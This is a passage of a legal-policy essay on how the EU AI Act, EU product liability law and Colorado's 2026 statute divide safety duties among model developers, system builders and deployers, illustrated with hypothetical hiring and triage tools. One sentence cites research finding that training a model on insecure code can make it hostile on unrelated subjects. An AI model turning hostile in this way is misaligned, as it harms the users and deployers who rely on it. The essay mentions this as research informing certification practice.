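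Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning that system. Each supplier would then collect what it needs from its own suppliers. The preamble partly supports this reading, since Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The proposal is also more practical, because a firm can't sign a contract with a company it can't identify, and an AI agent may call a web search service whose operator doesn't know a hiring tool is using it.

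The weakness of this approach is that the assistant's vendor would have no right under Article 25(4) to demand anything from the model's developer, because the vendor's own product isn't high-risk. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely does not address these earlier links and asks for guidance on them. The vendor would still receive the Annex XII documentation, but it would have to bargain for anything more.

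On Schnurr's reading, a provider can ask its suppliers only for the information it needs to meet a specific duty, and can ask for more about components that strongly affect the system's risks. The hiring firm could therefore ask a lot about the model that scores candidates but very little about the service that emails them.

### When the first provider drops out

Article 25(2) applies when a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, for example by substantially modifying it. The original vendor then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains the provider of the copies it sells to other customers. The vendor must still help the new provider. Since July 2026, the article has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing.

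A retailer that has retrained its hiring tool could, for instance, ask to run 5,000 old applications through the original version for comparison. But the vendor only has to disclose the failures it knows about, and Article 25(2) doesn't expressly require it to look for failures that matter to the customer's new use. The vendor of an ordinary chat assistant may have no suitable documentation, since the Act didn't require it to prepare a high-risk file. The amended text doesn't settle whether the vendor would have to write one.

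A vendor is exempt from these duties if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement may or may not also keep the vendor's own product out of the high-risk class. In the paper on modifications, Schnurr asks where the statement has to appear and whether the vendor must support it with technical safeguards.

Taken literally, the exception would oddly leave a vendor that forbids high-risk use as a provider of the changed system, while releasing one that permits it. This is because the exception begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and the same paragraph contains the sentence that releases the vendor from being the provider. The rest of the exception mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, so a court would probably confine it to those.

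Article 25(4) has no matching exception. Suppose the vendor of an assistant forbids its use in hiring, and a software firm builds a hiring tool on it anyway. The vendor owes the firm nothing under Article 25(2), but it must still agree to help under Article 25(4) because it supplies an AI system that is part of a high-risk system. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) too, unless they have a contract concerning the system and their conduct shows that they knew about the use and accepted it.

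That would be a sensible policy, because otherwise a customer could break the vendor's terms and then demand its help. But it is harder to find in the law, since in July 2026 lawmakers rewrote the relevant parts of both paragraphs and kept the exception only in the first. Under another passage of the preamble, available in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate whether their product becomes a high-risk system or a component of one, unless the Act provides otherwise. In practice, the vendor could probably avoid the dispute by closing the customer's account, since Article 25 doesn't oblige anyone to keep supplying a customer.

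### Trade secrets and bargaining power

Recital 88 also protects suppliers' trade secrets and intellectual property. Schnurr suggests handling information according to its sensitivity. A supplier could publish a general description of its product, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses or data sources, only to an authority or a trusted third party.

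Under the last option, the software firm would sign a declaration of conformity based partly on evidence it had never seen. A third party could at least tell the firm whether the evidence was adequate. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for sending the information to an authority instead of the firm.

A small firm may struggle to obtain even the less sensitive information. Punzi and colleagues observe that model developers have most of the expertise, testing resources and bargaining power. The new fines give developers a reason to negotiate. But both sides have a duty to make a written agreement, so a firm whose supplier refuses to sign could itself be in breach.

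The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues reported that it had not yet published any. In the meantime, companies can borrow from the model clauses for public AI purchases, drafted with the Commission's support in 2023, or from samples by the Society for Computers and Law. A city buying software through a public tender can insist on such clauses more easily than a five-person firm renting a model on standard terms.

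The most valuable clause for the hiring firm is probably one requiring the developer to give notice before changing the model, early enough for the firm to repeat its tests while the old version is still available. The developer has to give this notice without being asked, because the firm can't request information about a change it doesn't know is coming.

### What passes back up the chain

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report such an incident to the authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Injuries from medical devices are mostly reported through device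 law's own system instead.

The provider must then investigate, but Schnurr finds no duty in Article 73 for the provider's suppliers to cooperate. They must help only as far as Article 25(4) and the resulting contract require. Article 73 also doesn't require the provider to tell the model's developer about the incident. If three hiring tools built on the same model all begin rejecting applicants with foreign diplomas, each provider may investigate its own tool without learning about the other two. The developer has the best chance of spotting the pattern, but only if the providers tell it what they found. Schnurr suggests a shared incident database, like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

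Providers receive ordinary performance data less reliably than news of accidents. Under the Act, they must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and deployers are expected to supply some of it. The European Union has dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

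An investigation may also need logs that the provider does not hold. The provider must keep the logs it controls, but if its tool calls a model on the developer's computers, the record of the model's input and of which version produced the output may exist only there. The provider would need a contractual right to access those logs, and it would have to request them before the developer deleted them.

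The Act doesn't clearly require anyone to report a modification to the original vendor. In the paper on modifications, Schnurr notes that the new provider has to register its high-risk system in the EU database but has no direct duty to notify the original vendor. The vendor could therefore stop being the provider of a customer's copy, and acquire a duty to help that customer, without knowing that either had happened. It is also unsettled whether vendors must watch for modifications themselves, which would be very difficult for a company with thousands of customers connected to its system.

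### Who supervises which company

Under the amended Article 75, supervision depends partly on who developed the model. The AI Office alone supervises a system's provider if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it uses. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems.

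National authorities also remain responsible for supervising some AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. These include AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group.

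| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool that a software firm builds on a rented model, used by a retailer | National authority | National authority |
| Hiring tool that a model developer builds on its own model, used by a retailer | AI Office | National authority |
| The same tool, used by the developer on its own staff | AI Office | AI Office |
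| Medical device that a model developer builds on its own model, used by a hospital | National authority | National authority |

Centralizing some of this work makes sense because the Commission already supervises the models, and 27 national authorities would otherwise each have to learn how the same assistant works. But the arrangement in the second row of the table divides a single problem between two supervisors. If a national authority finds that the retailer's tool rejects older applicants, it can investigate the retailer but must send the AI Office a reasoned request to deal with the provider. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

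In the first row, the national authority supervises the tool but not the model inside it. If it can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

Incident reports for systems that the AI Office supervises go to the Office, which must forward the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. The amended article doesn't expressly require the Office to tell the authority in the country where the harm occurred. If a tool from a provider in Ireland harms someone in Portugal, the Portuguese authority may have to rely on the deployer's report.

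The amendments also make the Office responsible for third-party conformity assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises. These are mainly biometric systems, because national authorities still supervise most AI in regulated products. Notified bodies carry out the tests on the Commission's behalf, and the Office may later have to judge the resulting certificates. The Commission warns against this conflict of roles for other products.

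### One injury and the possible defendants

Fines from the AI Office go to the EU budget, so an injured person has to claim compensation separately. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Under both directives, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The old directive left unclear whether software counts as a product, but the new one expressly includes it, even when it runs in the cloud.

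Suppose that in 2028 a software firm sells a hospital a triage tool built on a language model that the firm rents from a developer. The developer later replaces the model with a version that misreads abbreviations in medical notes, and the firm doesn't repeat its tests. When a woman arrives with sepsis, a nurse types a few abbreviated words, and the tool gives the patient a low priority. She waits five hours and loses a leg.

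Her most straightforward claim is against the software firm, as the tool's manufacturer. She has to prove that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused her injury. The firm stays responsible for software updates within its control, including updates by others that it has authorized, so it can't defend itself by showing that the tool worked well on the day of the sale.

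She would find it very hard to prove a defect in a language model unaided. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the firm refuses, or if she shows that the tool breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once she shows they are likely. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

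A breach of the AI Act could therefore help her win. If the firm had put the tool into service in early 2027, before the duties on high-risk systems apply, she could not have relied on a breach of those duties, though she might have been able to rely on a breach of duties under device law.

She can also sue the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the tool defective. The developer would probably reply that a general-purpose model isn't defective merely because it ranks patients badly. It could also argue that the firm's design caused the failure, which is a recognized defence for component makers. Her claim would be stronger if the new version misread abbreviations in every kind of document. A clear warning against medical use would help the developer, because courts consider how a company presented its product.

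The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the firm had used such a model, she could still sue the firm for the defect, but she couldn't sue the model's author under this directive.

The hospital only used the tool, so her claim against it depends on national law on medical negligence. If the instructions told nurses to record their own priority first and the hospital dropped that step to save time, she would have good evidence of fault. The hospital's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturers owe her.

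If the hospital had substantially modified the tool without the firm's authorization, it could be liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the change didn't affect. But the directive imposes this liability only if the modifier supplies the product or puts it into service in the course of a commercial activity, and a public hospital might dispute that it did so.

If the software firm were based outside the EU, she could also sue its importer or authorized representative in the EU. A claim against a notified body that had assessed the tool would depend on national law, as it did for the women with PIP implants.

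When several defendants are liable for the same damage under the directive, she can claim the full amount from any of them. No contract can limit her rights, but the companies can agree among themselves who finally pays. If the court awards her €600,000 and the developer's terms cap its liability to the firm at €40,000, the firm may have to bear most of the loss even though the new model caused the failure. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover the money from small makers of its software components. It has no similar rule for a small firm that builds on a large developer's model.

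### Harm that falls outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. The company that fine-tuned a model into a companion app could therefore be liable if the app seriously harmed a user's mental health. Its fine-tuning was far below the Commission's one-third threshold, but liability law doesn't use that threshold, and the company is the app's manufacturer in any case.

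A rejected job candidate usually has no such injury. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive. The candidate can sue the employer under discrimination law, where the employer has to disprove discrimination once the candidate establishes facts that suggest it. Data protection law may support another claim. A claim against the software firm often depends on national fault law, under which the candidate generally has to show that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the rejection.

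In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims for damage caused by AI easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

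The rules on proving fault therefore still differ between member states. German law, for example, allows claims for breach of a statute that protects individuals, but it is unsettled which duties in the AI Act would qualify. A claim against the model's developer would be harder still for the candidate, because the Annex XII documentation goes to the software firm and the candidate may not know which model the hiring tool used.

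## Proposals for moving the line

The software firm in the hiring example has to certify a tool whose main component it can't inspect, and the employer has to oversee the tool with even less information. Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have proposed several other ways to divide the work. Whether any of them would work better depends on why the law divides responsibility.

### The premises of the division

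The argument for separating certification from authorization of use has five premises:

1. The maker knows the product better than anyone else does.
2. The user knows the setting better than anyone else does.
3. A stated purpose separates their tasks, because the maker assesses the product for that purpose and the user stays within it.
4. Each of them gets the information it needs from the other.
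5. Each is able to do its part and has a reason to do it.

A tower crane satisfies these premises fairly well, but a general-purpose model fits most of them poorly. The lack of a stated purpose is the biggest problem, because nobody can tell where the developer's task ends. The documents that the AI Act requires developers to pass downstream omit much of what a software firm needs. A small hospital may want to test what it buys but have too few patients to do so. The developer still knows the model better than anyone else, but can't reliably predict what it will do with an unfamiliar task.

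Knowing the setting may also help less with an AI model than with a crane. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices. Claude lost money at first, but a later version did much better there. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when the same system moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The newspaper's staff presumably knew their own office well, but they couldn't tell from that how an AI agent would behave in it.

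### More duties for model developers

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act applied most requirements only to high-risk uses, so it largely exempted developers of models with no specific intended use. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) urged lawmakers to regulate these developers too. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed it, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group whose staff helped lead the work.

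Supporters of placing duties on model developers argued that some faults originate in the model and reach every product built on it. For example, a model may have memorized phone numbers or medical documents from its training data. The companies that build on the model usually can't examine that data, and many are much smaller than the developer. If the developer had no duties of its own, it could profit from thousands of applications without being responsible for the model's faults in any of them.

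The signatories also opposed letting developers avoid responsibility with a disclaimer. The member states' draft at the time allowed this if a developer's instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The signatories compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which are usually a poor way to inform people how companies use their data.

The proposal accounts well for the unequal abilities of developers and customers. If a developer removes memorized medical records once, a thousand customers don't each have to build a filter. But the signatories went too far in claiming that these risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". A firm can block phone numbers in a model's answers, or decide not to use the model for a sensitive task. A customer's fine-tuning can also undo the developer's work, so someone has to test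 the fine-tuned model.

Giving developers more duties can't replace knowledge of where and how a model is used either. The signatories accepted that tests for bias will differ by country and application, and that companies using a model should be responsible for the context in which they use it. Teichmann adds that if the law placed every duty on providers, deployers might use AI recklessly because the provider had certified it.

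Lawmakers adopted part of the proposal when they gave model developers duties in Articles 53 and 55. But only developers of the most advanced models have to evaluate them and reduce risks, and a vendor that clearly forbids high-risk use can still avoid helping a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one.

### Regulating applications and uses

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, wanted the rules for high-risk AI to apply to particular applications, not to the pre-trained model. A developer that had to manage the risks of every possible high-risk use would need to study hiring, credit, border control and many other fields, including some where nobody would ever use its model. They thought the cost would be close to prohibitive. Only the largest companies could afford it, so the rule might also reduce competition.

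They still saw a role for developers. Non-discrimination rules, for instance, could apply directly to developers, because a skewed training set can harm people in many applications. In later work, Hacker and Holweg also assign developers part of the testing.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of open research problems, points out that rules about use may not deter a skilled malicious user, who can hide their identity to escape punishment. This is a good reason to require safeguards in a model that could help someone build a weapon. It matters much less for hiring or triage, because employers and hospitals are easy to identify.

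Regulating uses supplies the purpose that is missing when a model is certified on its own, since the company that chooses a use has to state and assess it. For ordinary organizations, the harder problem is being able to make that assessment. They may know very little about the model and lack the training data or engineers to evaluate it. The approach works best when the law also requires the developer to share information, as Colorado's does.

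### What is left of Colorado's law

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law with separate duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. On 14 May 2026 its governor signed a replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law.

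The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. The signed text and comparisons by the privacy group EPIC and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler show that much of the earlier law is gone.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and deployers take care to avoid discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Deployers run a risk management program and assess impacts | Yes | Removed |
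| Developers report known discrimination risks to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Developers give deployers documentation | Yes | Kept, but narrower |
| Deployers tell people about the technology | Yes | Kept |
| People can correct data and ask for human review | Yes | Kept, with limits |

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* calls the removed duties important safety and testing requirements. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that developers also no longer have to maintain a public inventory of use cases.

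Developers and deployers still have separate responsibilities, but the developer's is mainly to give the deployer information. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the developer to describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and to explain how to monitor it. The developer must also tell deployers about material updates, including parameter changes likely to affect the model's results. The EU AI Act leaves much of this to contracts. But Colorado only requires notice of updates "within a reasonable time", which may be too late for an employer that wants to test the new version before using it.

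The deployer must tell people that it uses the technology. If someone gets an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role. That person can ask for a review by someone who is trained, looks at the underlying evidence and doesn't simply accept the output. But the deployer has to offer the review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

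Neither the developer nor the deployer has to test whether the tool discriminates, but each can be liable under state anti-discrimination law if it does. Courts divide liability between them according to relative fault. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed, documented, configured or contracted for. Contracts generally can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination, whereas EU product liability law lets companies agree among themselves who finally pays for an injury. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these liability rules may lead companies to keep the governance measures the law no longer requires. A large employer with lawyers may well keep them, but a small one may not learn that it needed them until someone sues.

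Colorado's law leaves a gap when an employer adapts a general chat assistant for hiring. The law doesn't cover an assistant if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for decisions such as hiring and its use policy forbids them. If a retailer in Denver ignores the policy and sets up the assistant to rank job applicants, this exclusion probably no longer applies, so the retailer becomes a deployer and must inform the applicants. But the vendor doesn't have to give the retailer any documentation, because it never offered the assistant for hiring.

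In Colorado, a retailer that adapts an AI assistant to rank people doesn't become a developer if it uses the assistant only internally. Under the EU AI Act, the same retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to certify it. Colorado's rule is much easier for a small company to follow, but nobody has to check whether the assistant ranks people fairly before the retailer uses it.

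### Requiring a license first

Removing the duty to assess a tool beforehand puts more weight on lawsuits and fines after harm occurs. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) instead proposes that high-risk models be presumed unlawful until their developers justify them. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) develops this into a licensing scheme. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider would have to prove to a public authority that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. The authority could require audits and renewals, and a summary of the justification should be public.

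Malgieri and Pasquale argue that regulators can hurt people by acting late. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users who had come to depend on them suffered distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that a check before release would have spared it from having to choose between two harms.

A license could also depend on what the model is used for. In one of their examples, researchers used machine learning to detect tiny tremors in the mouse movements of people who later searched extensively for information about Parkinson's disease. A health care provider could get a license to use this method for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to avoid customers with the disease could not. They would also allow face recognition for finding terrorists but not for fining speeding drivers.

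These examples concern authorization of use, although the paper mainly proposes licensing the provider before the sale. Knowing that the tremor detector is accurate doesn't settle who should be allowed to use it. An authority that issued one license for both decisions would have to guess at the buyers' plans or attach conditions and check compliance later. A chat assistant has so many uses that an authority licensing only the product would learn very little about how people would use it.

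To protect small companies, Malgieri and Pasquale also suggest starting with the largest ones, for example by requiring basic proof of fairness and accuracy once a system affects over a million people. That threshold would weaken the main advantage of their proposal. A hiring tool that screens 20,000 applicants a month would take more than four years to reach it, and the authority would then face the same difficulty as in Italy. Malgieri and Pasquale recognize that a start-up's student-scoring system can be very risky, so they prefer lighter licenses to full exemptions for small companies.

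The paper also answers objections about cost and free speech. Fees could pay for the authority, as drug companies' fees help fund the FDA. In the United States, companies might claim a constitutional right to process and publish information, but the paper compares licenses to parade permits, which protect public safety without favouring any opinion.

Some researchers doubt that any applicant could pass. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) calls for regulators to presume that large models break the law, even without evidence of a particular violation, and for a moratorium on deploying them at scale. It bases this partly on mathematical limits to how secure and accurate such models can be. If those limits disqualify a model from every use, requiring a license would amount to a ban. That seems too broad, since a model that drafts advertisements can make mistakes without endangering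 anyone.

Requiring a license gives companies a strong reason to do their share of the work, because they can't sell until they have. It also forces them to state a purpose. But it doesn't give the authority any knowledge of its own. The FAA had to approve the 737 MAX before any airline could fly it, and still depended on Boeing to explain how the aircraft worked. Licensing therefore makes most sense for uses that are rare, dangerous and easy to describe, such as face recognition by the police.

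### Certifying a model as a component

Car makers often buy computer chips whose designers didn't know which car the chips would go into. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, calls a safety-related part developed this way a "safety element out of context".

The supplier first writes down its assumptions about the car, such as what the part will have to do, how dangerous a failure would be, and what other parts will do to limit the damage. It then designs and tests the part against those assumptions. The standard's requirements get stricter as the danger increases. The strictest level is ASIL D, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in cars. The car maker, as the integrator, compares every assumption with the actual car. If one doesn't hold, someone has to change the part, change the car, or show that the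 difference is harmless.

Suppose a supplier assumes that a separate circuit will restart its brake-control chip within 10 milliseconds if the chip freezes. If the circuit in one car takes 50 milliseconds, the chip's safety evidence doesn't cover that car, however good the chip is.

The automotive method requires the integrator to verify the supplier's assumptions one by one, which goes further than the declaration of incorporation for a robot arm. A model developer could similarly list its assumptions for customers to verify. Teichmann recommends third-party certification of general-purpose models so that customers don't have to repeat the same checks. If the certificate listed its assumptions, customers could also see which checks remained.

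For the hiring tool, the list might include these:

| Developer's assumption | How the software firm could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All CVs are in English | Measure the languages in a sample | Some applicants write in a style the developer never tested |
| The model can't send messages or open other files | Inspect its permissions | A later update gives it access |
| A recruiter reads every application before rejecting it | Examine the logs and watch recruiters work | Recruiters open the files but only skim them |
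| The firm uses the certified version | Compare version numbers | The developer changes the model without changing the number |

The scheme would partly make up for the missing purpose. The developer would have to specify only the conditions under which its evidence is valid, rather than foresee every use. The firm would also learn exactly what it needed to test.

Standards like ISO 26262 fit machine learning poorly. *Safely Entering the Deep* concludes that some of ISO 26262's process requirements can't apply to software built with machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends different requirements depending on whether anyone can fully specify what the software should do. Engineers can specify how a chip should respond to a voltage, but nobody has fully specified how to recognize every pedestrian, let alone how to rank applicants by merit.

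The 2017 paper also recommends limiting machine learning to individual components, because most techniques for system safety don't work when one trained program runs the whole system. ISO has since published a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, but the warning still applies to a chat assistant or an agent. Other parts of a car can catch a chip's mistake, whereas the model does nearly everything in an assistant and there may be little else to detect its errors.

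The developer may also leave out an assumption because it doesn't know the assumption matters. Before Betley and colleagues published their experiments in 2025, few developers would have thought to warn customers that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile on other subjects. A certificate therefore needs updating as researchers discover new ways for models to fail, and the developer has to tell firms that already rely on the certificate about the changes.

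Component certification would help most where a competent firm builds a product with one stable function. It would do little for a nurse who pastes notes into a chat assistant, because there is no one between the developer and the nurse to check the certification's assumptions.

### When the criteria point to different companies

Teichmann proposes four criteria for dividing duties along the chain. The control criterion favours giving a duty to whoever determines how the AI is designed or used, and the foreseeability criterion favours whoever can reasonably anticipate and prevent the harm. Under the benefit criterion, those who profit from AI should bear a matching share of the responsibility, much as a polluter pays for pollution. The fourth criterion, capability, depends on expertise, money and technical access.

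Teichmann finds that the criteria work together, using accuracy as an example. The developer trains a reliable model and discloses its limits, the system builder tests it for a particular application, and the deployer watches how it performs. This works because the task splits into parts that suit each of them, though some faults are harder to divide.

Suppose a five-person firm downloads an open model, fine-tunes it to give tenants legal advice, and sells subscriptions. The model sometimes reveals the names and phone numbers of real people, which it memorized during its original training.

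| Criterion | Who should deal with the fault? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The firm | The developer lost control of the copy when it published the model |
| Foreseeability | Mainly the developer | It knows the training data and that models can memorize them |
| Benefit | The firm | It earns the subscriptions, while the developer gave the model away |
| Capability | The developer | It has the data, staff and computers to retrain the model |

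Teichmann's reasoning supports both answers. He argues that developers of open models should have lighter duties because they lose control of them, but he also thinks a small company can't realistically retrain a model to fix its basic faults. For unclear cases, he suggests asking who has both control over the problem and the ability to fix it. Here nobody does, because the developer can train a cleaner model but can't replace the firm's copy, and the firm can withdraw its product but can't repair the model.

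The best answer is probably to divide the duty by time. The developer should test the model for memorized personal data before publishing it, while it has both the control and the capability to do so. Afterwards, the firm should test its own version, filter the answers, and stop selling the product if the filter doesn't work. Even a firm of five people can meet that last duty, although doing so could put it out of business. The AI Act doesn't require the developer to do this testing for an open model below the systemic-risk threshold, so any such duty would have to come from privacy law.
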